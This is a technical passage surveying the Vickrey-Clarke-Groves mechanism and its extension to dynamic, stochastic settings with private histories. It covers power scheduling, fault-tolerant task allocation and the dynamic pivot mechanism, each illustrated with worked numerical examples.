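# Extending the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to stochastic, dynamic settings with private histories

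## The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism and what a private history is

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set the rules of a collective decision when the people it affects hold information the decision-maker needs and may gain by misstating it. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is its best-known method of using payments to encourage honest answers. Each participant's payment depends on how his answer affects everyone else. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the mechanism's development to 1961–1973, from William Vickrey's auction to the more general payment rules of Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The original mechanism deals with a single decision. Economists and engineers have since tried to extend it to sequences of decisions in which random events occur along the way and each participant alone observes the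 ones that affect him.

### One decision, taken once

A planner (a government, an auctioneer, the operator of a power grid) has to choose one alternative $x$ from a set $X$. There are $n$ agents. Agent $i$ privately knows his type $\theta_i$, meaning whatever determines how much each alternative is worth to him, and his payoff from $x$ is $u_i(x,\theta_i)$, in money. He sends the planner a report $r_i$, which is a statement of his type and need not be true. The planner then picks an alternative and pays him a transfer $t_i$, negative if he has to pay. His utility is

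$$u_i(x,\theta_i)+t_i .$$

This form rests on two assumptions. The first is that utility is quasilinear, meaning that money is added to the payoff and the agent is risk-neutral. The second is that values are private, meaning that agent $i$'s payoff depends on his own type and the decision, not on what the others know. For example, a bidder for an oil field does not have private values if seeing a rival's geological survey would change his estimate of what the field is worth.

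The planner wants an efficient decision, one that maximises the sum of all payoffs. Write $x^*(r)$ for the decision that would be efficient if the reports $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ were true. The planner usually also wants participation and budget balance. Participation requires that no agent end up worse off than if he had stayed out. Budget balance requires that the transfers sum to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group. Some papers, including *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ma and Kumar, 2019), use "budget balance" for the weaker requirement that the planner run no deficit, which is easier to meet.

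If the planner merely asks, anyone who gains a little from a project has reason to claim that he gains a fortune. Groves's remedy is to pay each agent the sum of the other agents' reported payoffs, plus a term that he cannot influence:

$$t_i(r)=\sum_{j\neq i}u_j\big(x^*(r),r_j\big)+h_i(r_{-i}).$$

Here $r_{-i}$ stands for everybody's reports except agent $i$'s, and $h_i$ can be any function of them.

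The proof that honesty is now best takes a few lines. Fix the other agents' reports, true or false. Agent $i$'s utility is

$$u_i\big(x^*(r),\theta_i\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}u_j\big(x^*(r),r_j\big)+h_i(r_{-i}).$$

He cannot affect the last term. The other terms add up to the group's total payoff, calculated from his true type and the others' reports, and his own report affects this total only through the decision. If he reports $\theta_i$, the planner chooses the alternative that maximises this total, so a lie cannot increase it. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, explained that this works because the individual's objective coincides with society's under such a scheme. He credited Groves and Martin Loeb with the first general proof, and Clarke with an earlier one for types described by a single number.

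The argument holds even if the other agents lie, but it requires private values. If agent $i$'s payoff depended on $\theta_j$ and agent $j$ had lied, the planner would no longer be maximising the total that agent $i$ cares about.

The choice of $h_i$ decides who pays whom. Clarke's choice gives the pivot payment:

$$t_i(r)=\sum_{j\neq i}u_j\big(x^*(r),r_j\big)-\max_{x\in X}\sum_{j\neq i}u_j(x,r_j).$$

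The subtracted term is the highest total payoff the others could have had if the decision had been made for them alone. Agent $i$ therefore pays the loss that his presence causes them, which is zero if the decision is also the one they would have chosen without him. With a single object for sale, this is Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the object was worth to the bidder he displaced. When the agent is honest, his own payoff plus the pivot payment equals his marginal contribution, which is the highest total payoff with him minus the highest total payoff without him.

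### Three neighbours and a bridge

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) works through a small example in which three neighbours must decide whether to build a footbridge. Each neighbour independently either gains 10 from the bridge or loses 6, with equal probability, and all three get zero if it is not built. Building is efficient when at least two of them gain. The table gives the transfers, in the order of the reports, under the pivot rule and under the simplest Groves rule, which sets $h_i$ to zero.

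| Reports | Decision | Pivot transfers | Groves transfers with $h_i=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, −6, 10 | do not build | −4, −4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −6, 10, 10 | build | 0, 0, 0 | 20, 4, 4 |
| 10, 10, 10 | build | 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20 |
| −6, −6, −6 | do not build | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, without the first neighbour, the other two report −6 and 10, a total of 4 in favour, so they would build the bridge. With his report included, they don't build it. The other two lose 4 as a result, so he pays 4. The second neighbour also pays 4, for the same reason. The third doesn't change the decision, because the other two would refuse the bridge without her.

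The first neighbour would do worse by claiming to gain 10. The planner would then build, and the neighbour would owe nothing because the others want to build, but he would suffer the loss of 6. He would end up at −6, compared with −4 if he reported honestly.

Whether someone gains by taking part depends on what happens if they stay out. His −4 is worse than zero, but if he stays out, the other two build the bridge anyway and he loses 6, so he is better off taking part. In a power market, a firm that stays out neither trades nor pays, so zero is the right comparison, and it is the one Ma and Kumar use.

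The last two columns differ only in the payments. Under the pivot rule, the neighbours pay 8 in the top row, and the planner has to keep it or spend it elsewhere. With $h_i=0$, the planner pays out 28 when two neighbours gain and 60 when all three do.

### What the static theory rules out

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that if agents may have any valuations over the alternatives, the Groves rules are the only payment rules that make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others do while the planner chooses efficiently. A planner who also wants to waste no money must therefore look for a suitable rule among them. Holmström extended the result to any set of valuations in which each valuation can be turned smoothly into any other without leaving the set. Every convex set qualifies, so knowing in advance that valuations are, say, concave or quadratic gives the planner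 no other rules to choose from.

His proof writes any candidate transfer as the Groves sum plus a remainder $g$, which may depend on the agent's own report. Honesty maximises the total payoff, by the definition of an efficient decision. It must also maximise the total payoff plus $g$, or the agent would lie. Suppose the agent's true valuation changes gradually from one function to another. At a maximum, a slight change of report has no first-order effect, so both maximised values change only at the rate at which the valuation itself changes. Their difference, $g$, is therefore constant, which makes the transfer rule a member of the Groves family.

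The argument requires a continuous path between types, so it does not apply when types are discrete, and Holmström noted that counterexamples are easy to find. In the neighbours' case, if the only types are 10 and −6, a majority vote without payments is efficient and nobody gains by voting against their own interest. The vote is no longer reliably efficient once losses can take any size, because a neighbour who would lose 25 should outweigh two who would gain 10 each. If neighbours can instead report their losses without paying anything, one who would lose 6 will claim to lose 25.

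The uniqueness result makes the budget problem serious, because it leaves only the functions $h_i$ to solve it with. Add up the Groves transfers. Each agent's payoff appears in the transfers of the $n-1$ others, so the sum is

$$(n-1)\,W(r)+\sum_i h_i(r_{-i}),$$

where $W(r)$ is the highest total payoff at the reports $r$. For the sum to be zero everywhere, $W$ has to split into $n$ pieces, each of which ignores one agent's report. For the neighbours it does not. $W$ is 30 when all three gain, 14 when two do, and zero otherwise. Take $W$ at three gains, subtract it at each of the three profiles with two gains, add it at each of the three with one gain, and subtract it at none. Any piece that ignores somebody's report cancels out of this calculation, so a balanced rule would need a result of zero. The result is $30-42+0-0=-12$. No Groves rule, symmetric or not, balances the bridge.

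Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, turned the same test into a condition on derivatives. They showed that, under mild smoothness conditions, balance is impossible with two agents if any small change in either report changes the decision. For three or more agents, Groves and Loeb had found an exception. Suppose the decision is a quantity $K$ of some public good and agent $i$'s payoff is $\theta_iK-K^2/2$. The efficient quantity is the average of the $\theta_i$, and the highest total payoff is $(\sum_i\theta_i)^2/2n$. Its expansion contains only squares and pairwise products, so with at least three agents every term omits at least one agent's $\theta_i$. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that quadratic payoffs were the only nontrivial exception.

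Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, found that in a broad class of problems, any mechanism that nobody can manipulate misses the optimum at virtually every preference profile. Money that leaves the group counts as waste here, even if the decision itself is right.

The imbalance can go in either direction. In a public decision like the bridge, pivot transfers are never positive, so the planner runs a surplus and meets the weaker no-deficit requirement. Trade can produce a deficit because removing an agent also removes what he brings. Suppose a seller can make a good for 2 and a single buyer values it at 5. Without the buyer, the seller would avoid a cost of 2, so the buyer pays 2. Without the seller, the buyer would lose a good worth 5, so the seller receives 5, leaving the planner 3 short. Ma and Kumar find the same shortfall in electricity markets, where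 the operator would have to subsidise producers and consumers to make them report truthfully. They cite Green and Laffont for the general result that no mechanism always delivers dominant honesty, efficiency, participation and the absence of a deficit together.

### What honesty has to be best against

A planner who needs payments to balance can accept a weaker guarantee that agents will report truthfully, and the standard equilibrium concepts specify how weak that guarantee is.

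The Groves proof shows that honesty is a dominant strategy, the most demanding of three standards for truthful reporting. A dominant strategy is best for an agent whatever the others do, even if they act against their own interests. In an ex post equilibrium, honesty is best for an agent whatever types the others have, provided that they are honest, so he would not regret telling the truth if he later learned their types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, honesty is best on average, given the probabilities he assigns to the others' types and again provided that they are honest, but he may well regret it afterwards. The expected-externality mechanism, also called AGV, balances the budget but makes honesty only a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because it pays an agent for the average effect of his report on the others instead of the actual effect.

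Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, other strategies may do equally well, and these ties can lead to an inefficient outcome. Csóka gives the example of a Vickrey auction in which one bidder values the object at 0 or 2 and the other at 1 or 3. If the first always bids 0 and the second always bids 3, neither can gain by changing his bid alone, so this is an equilibrium. But when the true values are 2 and 1, the object goes to the second bidder, who values it less. Dominance also doesn't prevent groups of agents from gaining by coordinating their lies.

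In a one-shot decision with private values, ex post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility are equivalent. Any report agent $j$ sends could have come from an honest agent, so if truthful reporting is optimal against all honest opponents, whatever their types, it is also optimal against opponents who lie.

That stops being true as soon as there is a second decision. Suppose the neighbours decide on one bridge today and another tomorrow, with fresh types each day and the pivot rule on both days. Today the first neighbour loses 6 and the others report −6 and 10, as in the top row of the table. Tomorrow the second neighbour will report −6 regardless, and the third will report 10 if today's bridge is built and −6 if it is not. If the first neighbour is honest today, he ends the day at −4, then faces two reports of −6 tomorrow and gets zero whatever his type. If he lies to get today's bridge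 built, he ends the day at −6, but tomorrow he faces reports of −6 and 10. Honest reporting tomorrow then gives him 10 if he gains from the second bridge and −4 if he does not, an average of 3. Lying today therefore gives him an average total of −3, compared with −4 for honesty.

The third neighbour's report about tomorrow's bridge depends on what happened to today's, and an honest neighbour's would not. If the other neighbours are honest, the first has no reason to lie, so honest reporting is still an ex post equilibrium. It is no longer a dominant strategy, even though each day's payments are sound when taken alone.

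### Sequence, chance and private histories

Making several decisions in a row is the mildest complication beyond the one-shot setting. If nothing random happens, each agent can describe his whole future at the start. The planner can then treat the entire schedule as a single alternative and settle all payments at once, which leaves the other agents no chance to react. Ma and Kumar prove that honesty is again a dominant strategy in this case.

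Chance events make a fixed schedule wasteful. The operator of a wind farm cannot know on Monday how hard the wind will blow on Thursday, and so should not commit to Thursday's output yet. The efficient policy becomes a rule that prescribes a decision for every course of events, and the total payoff in the Groves formula becomes the continuation value, which is the expected total payoff from that point on. If everyone could see the chance events, the one-shot proof would still hold with expected payoffs in place of certain ones, because the planner would be choosing a plan with more branches.

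Much of the difficulty arises when only the agent sees the chance events. An agent's private history is the record of chance events, observations and actions that he has seen or taken and the others have not. In *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes*, Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2010) separate the two sides' records for a seller who repeatedly offers an item to buyers who learn its value from use. The seller's record contains all past reports, allocations and payments, and any public experiences with the item. A buyer's record contains the past allocations and payments, his own reports, his initial type and his private experiences with the item. Both records include the buyer's reports, but only he knows which of them were true. When agents also do work that the planner cannot observe, their private histories include their actions. In Csóka's model of a project,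 for example, each worker's history records his hidden actions and the chance events that only he observed.

Private histories matter because an agent can base false reports on them. As Ma and Kumar point out, he can make a false report depend on his own earlier reports, which may themselves have been false, and on past allocations, from which he can infer what the others have reported. With one bridge, a neighbour has four possible reporting strategies, because he has two possible types and two possible reports for each. With two bridges, he has 1,024 if he sees the first decision before making his second report. That report can depend on his type today, his type tomorrow and the first decision, which gives eight situations and $2^8=256$ strategies for the second report. Each of these can be combined with any of the four strategies for the first. Only one of the 1,024 is honest throughout,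 and a proof that honesty is optimal must show that it does at least as well as all the others. Ma and Kumar conjecture that no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy for agents with general random dynamics.

It also becomes less clear what an honest report should contain. If only an agent's current type bears on his future, reporting it truthfully today corrects the planner's information, whatever he said yesterday. If his past matters too, the planner's calculations will still rely on yesterday's lie unless he truthfully reports his whole history. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, stresses this distinction between reporting current types and reporting complete private histories. Tian adds that when agents can act unobserved, the planner has to guard against them combining false reports with later hidden choices.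 For example, a contractor who falsely reports a broken machine on Monday can work slowly on Tuesday so that his results match the report.

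## Two easier cases: a power schedule without chance and a single job that may fail

The Groves argument applies almost unchanged to decisions made over time if nothing random happens. It also applies to a single decision with a random outcome, but if agents privately know their own odds, the planner must observe the outcome before finalizing the payments.

### A schedule settled in advance

Ma and Kumar start from a power market without random events. The planner is the operator of the grid, and the agents are firms that produce or consume electricity in each of $T$ periods. Firm $i$ enters period $k$ in a state $s_i(k)$, such as the speed of a turbine's rotor. It then takes an action $a_i(k)$, the amount of power it consumes, which is negative for a producer. The state and the action together determine its payoff for the period, $F_i(s_i(k),a_i(k))$, and its next state:

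$$s_i(k+1)=g_i\big(s_i(k),a_i(k)\big).$$

Each firm reports its payoff function $F_i$, its dynamics $g_i$ and its starting state $s_i(1)$ once, before the first period. The operator then chooses every firm's action in every period to maximise the sum of the reported payoffs, subject to the reported dynamics and to production equalling consumption in each period.

This is the one-shot problem with longer objects in it. A firm's type is the triple $(F_i,g_i,s_i(1))$, and the alternative $x$ is one long vector that lists all the actions. The pivot payment becomes a single lump sum for all $T$ periods:

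$$t_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\hat F_j\big(s_j^*(k),a_j^*(k)\big)-\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\hat F_j\big(s_j^{(i)}(k),a_j^{(i)}(k)\big).$$

Hats mark reported functions, stars mark the best plan for everyone, and the superscript $(i)$ marks the best plan for the others alone.

To show that honesty remains a dominant strategy, Ma and Kumar need one addition to the Groves proof. The proof already covers any lie that leads to a plan the firm can physically carry out, because the operator could also have chosen that plan after an honest report. This argument doesn't apply when the firm cannot carry out the plan, so Ma and Kumar set a firm's payoff to minus infinity for any plan that violates its true dynamics or capacity limits. A lie that leads to such a plan is therefore also no better than the truth.

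Suppose a town needs one unit of power in each of two periods. Plant A can supply it at a cost of 5 per period. Plant B's cost is 8 in its first period, because it has to start up, and 1 in the next if it keeps running. An operator who holds a separate auction in each period compares 5 with 8 both times and chooses A twice, at a total cost of 10. An operator who compares whole schedules finds that running B throughout costs 9, while switching plants midway costs 13 in either order. B wins and receives 10, the cost of serving the town without B, so its gain of 1 equals its marginal contribution.

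Separate auctions would also give B a reason to lie. If B bid 4 in the first period against A's 5, it would win, receive 5 and lose 3. It would then be running, so it could win the second auction at a cost of 1, receive 5 again and gain 4. B would earn a total of 1 by understating its cost and nothing by bidding honestly. With one payment for the whole schedule, B gets the same 1 by telling the truth.

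The minus infinity in the proof represents a penalty. Suppose B has to shut down for maintenance after one period and conceals this. The operator schedules it for both periods and owes it 10. If B could collect the 10, run for one period at a cost of 8 and then stop, it would gain 2 and the town would have no power in the second period. A real operator would need to meter B's output and fine it more than 2 for departing from the schedule.

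One report is enough because anyone who knows a firm's starting state, its dynamics and its scheduled actions can calculate all its later states. Since the operator doesn't ask for a second report, a firm has no later report to falsify and can't make its report depend on an earlier decision, the way the third neighbour did with the two bridges. This changes once each firm's state also moves at random and only the firm sees it, because the operator then needs new reports as the schedule unfolds.

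### A job that may fail

The second case is a single decision with an uncertain result. A planner values a job at 20 if it succeeds and at nothing if it fails. Contractor P would spend 4 on an attempt and succeed with probability 0.9. Contractor Q would spend 2 and succeed with probability 0.6. The expected total payoff is $0.9\times20-4=14$ with P and $0.6\times20-2=10$ with Q, so P should get the job.

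If everyone knows the probabilities and only the costs are private, the static mechanism works with expected payoffs in place of certain ones. The planner counts as a participant, with an expected payoff of 18 if P does the job. Without P, 10 is available, so P is paid 18 − 10 = 8 whether or not the job succeeds, for a net gain of 4.

The substitution fails when each contractor alone knows its chance of success. Suppose Q claims to be certain of succeeding. Q wins because its reported total, $20-2=18$, exceeds P's 14. The planner pays Q 6, which is the planner's supposed payoff of 20 minus the 14 available from P. The attempt costs Q 2, so Q gains 4, while the true expected total falls from 14 to 10. P has the same reason to exaggerate. If both claim certainty, their reports differ only in cost, and the planner hires the cheaper and less reliable contractor.

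Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, traced the failure to the planner's payoff, which depends on how reliable the contractor really is as well as on which contractor gets the job. The planner's values are therefore not private in the sense that the Groves proof requires, and a contractor can inflate the reported probability that sets its own payment. Their remedy, first presented at a conference in 2002, replaces that probability with the actual result.

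Let $V$ be the value of success, and let $\mu$ be 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails. The planner hires the contractor with the highest reported expected total, $\hat p_iV-\hat c_i$, and pays the winner

$$t_i=V\mu-\max_{k\neq i}\big(\hat p_kV-\hat c_k\big).$$

The maximum includes the option of leaving the job undone, which is worth zero. Losing contractors neither pay nor receive anything. The table compares this rule with payments based on reports alone.

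| Winner and payment rule | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Winner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q claims certainty, reports alone | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Q claims certainty, actual result | 6 | −14 | −4 |
| P is honest, actual result | 10 | −10 | 4 |

The winner's average utility is $p_iV-c_i$ minus the best total reported by its rivals. Here $p_i$ and $c_i$ are the true probability and cost, because a report doesn't affect how often the job succeeds. A contractor's report can change only whether it wins. It wants to win if its true expected total is higher than the best reported by its rivals, and an honest report wins in exactly those cases. This holds even if the rivals lie, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

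The charge for failure is needed to make exaggeration unprofitable. If the planner instead paid a flat 10 for success and nothing for failure, Q would still claim it was certain to succeed, because winning the job would earn it $0.6\times10-2=4$ on average.

In effect, the planner sells the job. P pays 10 for it and collects 20 if it succeeds. The planner ends up with 10 in either case, and the winner bears all the risk.

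### Fines, and what happens without them

That risk can be large compared with the reward. In an example from Porter and colleagues, the winner spends 60 on the attempt, succeeds with probability 0.9 and gains 19 on average. If the attempt fails, the winner also owes the planner 110, for a total loss of 170. They knew of no general way to reduce such fines. The planner could add a fixed sum to each agent's payment to cover its highest possible cost, but they considered the resulting payments unacceptably high.

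A planner who cannot charge for failure may have to give up efficiency. Suppose a contractor could be like P or like Q, and the planner has another offer with an expected total of 12. An efficient planner would hire the contractor only if it is like P. With a payment of 8 for success and a charge of 12 for failure, a contractor like P gains 2 on average and one like Q loses 2, so only a contractor like P takes the job. If the planner can pay only for success, the payment has to be at least $4/0.9\approx4.44$ to attract a contractor like P. But any payment above $2/0.6\approx3.33$ also attracts one like Q, which would therefore pretend to be like P.

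Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, proved the general version of this result. In their model, the planner pays only for success, never charges for failure, and cannot observe whether the winner chooses to make an effort. Incentives then depend only on the ratio of cost to success probability, and lowering a contractor's ratio must never reduce its chance of winning. They look for the mechanism that earns the planner the most, which need not be efficient. For one job, they find an optimal mechanism that is easy to compute and makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. With several jobs, an optimal mechanism may not exist. In their counterexample, the planner can always earn a little more by making certain assignments rarer and raising their success payments.

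Fines become much less of a problem if the planner can check what the work cost. Porter and colleagues propose reimbursing each agent's actual cost and giving every agent a small share of the realised total payoff. Suppose P and Q each get a 5% share. Both expect 0.7 if P does the job and 0.5 if Q does it, so neither gains by steering the job to the wrong contractor. If P fails, it loses only 0.2. The planner keeps 12.6 on average, compared with 10 under the rule with fines. However, the guarantee of honesty weakens to an ex post equilibrium, because a contractor's share depends on whether the other has told the truth about its own reliability.

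All these rules assume that contractors know their own chances. A contractor that honestly overestimates its chances will win jobs and lose money on them. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to predict whether they would solve each of 93 programming tasks. The models' average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%, while their success rates all lay between 75% and 81%. Simulated auctions based on these predictions did much worse than they would have with full information.

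### Several jobs at once

If the planner has several independent jobs whose values add up, it can apply the rule to each separately. Porter and colleagues prove that honesty is still a dominant strategy, the allocation is efficient, honest agents do not lose on average, and the planner does not lose either.

The planner's guarantee no longer holds if the jobs are worth more together than apart. Suppose two jobs are worth 3 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Each of two agents can do only one of them, always succeeds, and has a cost of either 0 or 2. If one agent has a cost of 2 and the other a cost of 0, doing both jobs is efficient, and the first agent must receive at least 2 or it will not take part. It must also receive at least 2 if its cost is 0, because otherwise it would claim a cost of 2. The same reasoning applies to the other agent. When both costs are 0, the planner therefore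 pays at least 4 for something worth 3. Under Porter and colleagues' rule it pays 6, because each agent's presence adds 3 to the total. Neither agent can fail in this example, so the deficit has the same cause as the one in static trade.

Execution uncertainty creates a new difficulty when an agent can start its job only after another agent has finished its own. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery network. Suppose delivering a parcel is worth 20 and each attempt to carry it costs 1. Carrier 1 can take the parcel directly, with a 0.1 chance of success. There is also a longer route, where carrier 1 takes the first leg and carrier 2 the second, each with a 0.5 chance of success. The longer route has an expected net value of $0.25\times20-1-0.5=3.5$, because carrier 2 incurs its cost only if the parcel reaches it. The direct route has an expected net value of 1, so the planner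 chooses the longer one.

The payment to carrier 2 is the others' realised payoff minus the 1 available without carrier 2, which is 18 if the parcel arrives and −2 if it does not. If carrier 1 has been honest, carrier 2 gains 2.5 on average. But if carrier 1 claims a 0.5 chance on the first leg and in fact always loses the parcel there, carrier 2 pays 2 every time without receiving a parcel. Carrier 2 would then do better to claim that it could never complete the second leg, because the planner would switch to the direct route and carrier 2 would break even on average. Its best report depends on whether carrier 1 has told the truth, so honesty is not a dominant strategy.

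With independent jobs, the planner can protect each agent from this by calculating its payment from its own result and the others' reported probabilities, so the payment does not change if the others exaggerate and then fail. This protection is incomplete when jobs form a chain, because the agent's own costs depend on whether the earlier work succeeds. Porter and colleagues prove that with dependent jobs, no mechanism can combine honesty as a dominant strategy, efficiency, participation and a planner who never expects a loss, even if the planner's values are additive. If the values are also not additive, the first three are incompatible.

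The payment rule for chains uses everyone's actual results and makes honesty an ex post equilibrium. If carrier 1 is honest, carrier 2 has no reason to lie, whatever the true probabilities are. Agents are guaranteed not to lose by participating only on average, and only if the others are honest. An agent may therefore have to pay because someone else failed, as carrier 2 does when the parcel never reaches it.

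### How far payments on results can go

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016), in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, asked how general this ex post result is. They let an agent's payoff depend in any way on who does which task and on everyone's chances of success. Payments on results then make honesty an ex post equilibrium for all possible types if and only if every valuation is multilinear in the success probabilities. This means that for each agent $j$, with the other probabilities held fixed,

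$$v_i=p_j\,v_i(\text{$j$ succeeds})+(1-p_j)\,v_i(\text{$j$ fails}).$$

In economic terms, every agent must be risk-neutral about every other agent's failures. This is necessary because the payments reward agent $j$ for each result separately, and $j$ cares about the average of those rewards. If a customer's valuation were proportional to the square of $p_j$, that average would differ from the value the planner uses to compare allocations. Zhao and colleagues show that, for some choices of the other valuations, $j$ would then gain by steering the planner to a worse allocation.

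In the more general setting of Zhao and colleagues, the guarantee of participation is also weaker. An agent with no task may dislike what the others do, like a resident beside a building site. If the planner would make the same decision without him, he receives no payment and still bears the nuisance. They prove that the mechanism guarantees participation exactly when agents without tasks are never harmed by the tasks of others.

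A different problem arises when others have evidence about an agent's reliability. In an example from *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014), two agents could each do a job worth 1 at no cost, and the planner estimates each agent's chance of success by averaging both agents' opinions. Agent 1 rates itself at 0.6 and agent 2 at 1. Agent 2 rates itself at 0.6 and agent 1 at 0.8. The averages are 0.7 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2, so agent 2 should get the job.

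Suppose the planner uses Porter and colleagues' payments and ignores an agent's opinions when calculating what the others could achieve without that agent. Agent 1 can then win the job by rating agent 2 at zero, which lowers agent 2's average rating to 0.3. The payment calculation leaves out agent 1's opinions, so it uses agent 2's own estimate of 0.6. Agent 1 therefore pays 0.6 for a job that yields 0.7 on average, and gains 0.1 by underrating agent 2.

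Ramchurn and colleagues prevent this by making the losers' payments depend on the result too. Each agent's utility becomes the realised total minus an amount that its own report cannot affect, so agent 1 benefits when the better agent gets the job. In a version of the example where all opinions lie between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent receives 0.4 if the job succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, whoever does the work. The planner has to apply these payments to everyone who gives an opinion, so losers share the risk of a failure they did not cause. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if agents take one another's reported opinions at face value; otherwise it is an ex post equilibrium.

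So far, agents have failed only by accident. When jobs are independent, payments that depend on results also deter deliberate failure. If P took the job above and didn't attempt it, it would owe 10 for certain and give up an average gain of 4. *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, by Zhang and de Weerdt, shows that the timing of the payment matters, using a task worth 10 to agent 1. Agent 1 can do the first step at a cost of 8, and agent 2 can do the second at a cost of 1. The VCG payment to agent 2 is $10-8=2$. If the planner pays in advance, agent 2 gains 2 by doing nothing but only 1 by doing its step.

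Porter and colleagues could not extend their result for dependent jobs to deliberate failures, because an agent that fails an early task on purpose may avoid the cost of a later one. Zhang and de Weerdt prove that when such failures are possible, no efficient mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, even if the planner pays afterwards and can identify who failed. Their mechanism fines the agent responsible at least as much as it could have gained and compensates the others, which makes honesty an ex post equilibrium. But because the planner cannot tell a deliberate failure from an accident, Zhang and de Weerdt could not combine these fines with Porter and colleagues' payments. They left open the case in which both kinds of failure occur.

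## Sharing one machine among users who learn its value by using it

In the previous cases, a contractor had all his private information before the work began. Here, a user learns more about what the machine is worth to him each time he uses it, so the planner has to keep asking him. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the pivot payment to such problems, where the planner's decisions are public but each user alone sees how his own valuation changes.

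### A payment for every period

In each period $t=0,1,2,\dots$ the planner makes a decision $a_t$, such as who gets the machine. Agent $i$'s type in that period is his state $\theta_{i,t}$, for example everything he has learned about the machine so far. The decision and his state together determine his payoff, $v_i(a_t,\theta_{i,t})$, and the probabilities of his next state. This is a Markov decision problem, meaning that the past affects the future only through the present state. Everyone knows the payoff functions and the probabilities, so the states are the only private information. The agents' states change independently of one another, and all agents discount future payoffs by the same factor $\delta$ per period.

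The continuation value $W$ is the highest expected total payoff from now on:

$$W(\theta)=\max_{a}\Big\{\sum_{j}v_j(a,\theta_j)+\delta\,E\big[W(\theta')\mid a,\theta\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\theta'$ is the next period's list of states. Leaving agent $i$'s payoff out of the sum gives $W_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$, the most that the others could expect if the planner made every decision for them alone. In each period, the agents report their states, the planner takes the efficient decision $a^*$, and agent $i$ pays

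$$p_i=W_{-i}(\theta_{-i})-\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*,\theta_j)+\delta\,E\big[W_{-i}(\theta'_{-i})\mid a^*\big]\Big).$$

The bracket contains what the others get today, plus the most they could expect from tomorrow on, given the states today's decision leaves them in. The agent therefore pays for the harm today's decision does to the others, including harm they will only feel later. He does not yet pay for tomorrow's decision. No decision can give the others more than $W_{-i}$, so the payment is never negative and the planner runs no deficit in any period.

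With these payments, an honest agent's expected utility from any period on equals his marginal contribution, $W(\theta)-W_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$. To see why, suppose this is already true from tomorrow on. If today's decision is $a$, the agent's utility is then

$$v_i(a,\theta_i)-p_i+\delta\,E\big[W(\theta')-W_{-i}(\theta'_{-i})\mid a\big].$$

Substituting the payment cancels the terms in tomorrow's $W_{-i}$ and leaves

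$$\sum_j v_j(a,\theta_j)+\delta\,E\big[W(\theta')\mid a\big]-W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}).$$

If the user is honest, the planner chooses $a^*$, the sum of the first two terms is $W(\theta)$, and the claim holds today as well. When the number of periods is finite, we start from the last period, which is an ordinary static decision, and work backwards. When it is infinite, discounting makes the distant future negligible.

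The same expression shows that honesty is optimal. A lie affects the agent's utility only by changing $a$, and $W(\theta)$ is by definition the highest value that the first two terms can reach, so a single lie followed by honesty cannot help. A plan with several lies cannot help either, because the agent could replace the last lie with the truth without losing utility, then the one before it, and so on. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (Yoon, 2020) gives this proof for a family of payment rules.

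The proof holds for any current states of the other agents and after any history of reports, true or false, because today's reports replace yesterday's. But it assumes that the others are honest now and later. Honesty is therefore a periodic ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, since other agents could react to earlier reports, as with the two bridges. The qualifier "periodic" is needed because an agent may still regret an honest report once he learns how things turned out.

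No agent gains by leaving, either. If agent $i$ leaves for good, the planner decides for the others alone, and agent $i$ gets whatever those decisions give him. The efficient policy produces at least as large a total as those decisions do, so his marginal contribution is at least what he would get by leaving. The planner has no reason to abandon the plan later, because a policy that maximises the total from today on also maximises the total from tomorrow on. The planner only has to commit to the current period's payments.

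### Two users and two periods

Suppose two users want a machine that only one can use at a time. There are two periods and no discounting. User A values the machine at 6 per period and knows this. User B is equally likely to value it at 10 or 0 per period, so his expected value is 5, and he will learn which it is by using the machine once.

If A goes first, nobody learns anything, so A is still the better choice in the second period and the total is 12. If B goes first, he gets 5 on average, and in the second period the planner can give the machine to B if it is worth 10 to him and to A otherwise. That makes the second period worth 8 on average, and the total 13. The efficient policy therefore tries B first.

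Without B, A would have had 12. When B goes first, A gets nothing in the first period and can still have 6 in the second, so B pays $12-(0+6)=6$. If B keeps the machine in the second period, he pays 6 again, because A loses another 6. B loses 1 on average in the first period and gains 4 in the second with probability one half. His expected gain is $-1+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4=1$, which equals his marginal contribution, $13-12$.

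The table shows the consequences of B's two possible lies in the second period.

| What B has learned | If he is honest | If he lies |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is worth 10 to him | keeps it, pays 6, gains 4 | claims 0, gives it up, gains 0 |
| The machine is worth 0 to him | gives it up, gains 0 | claims 10, keeps it, loses 6 |

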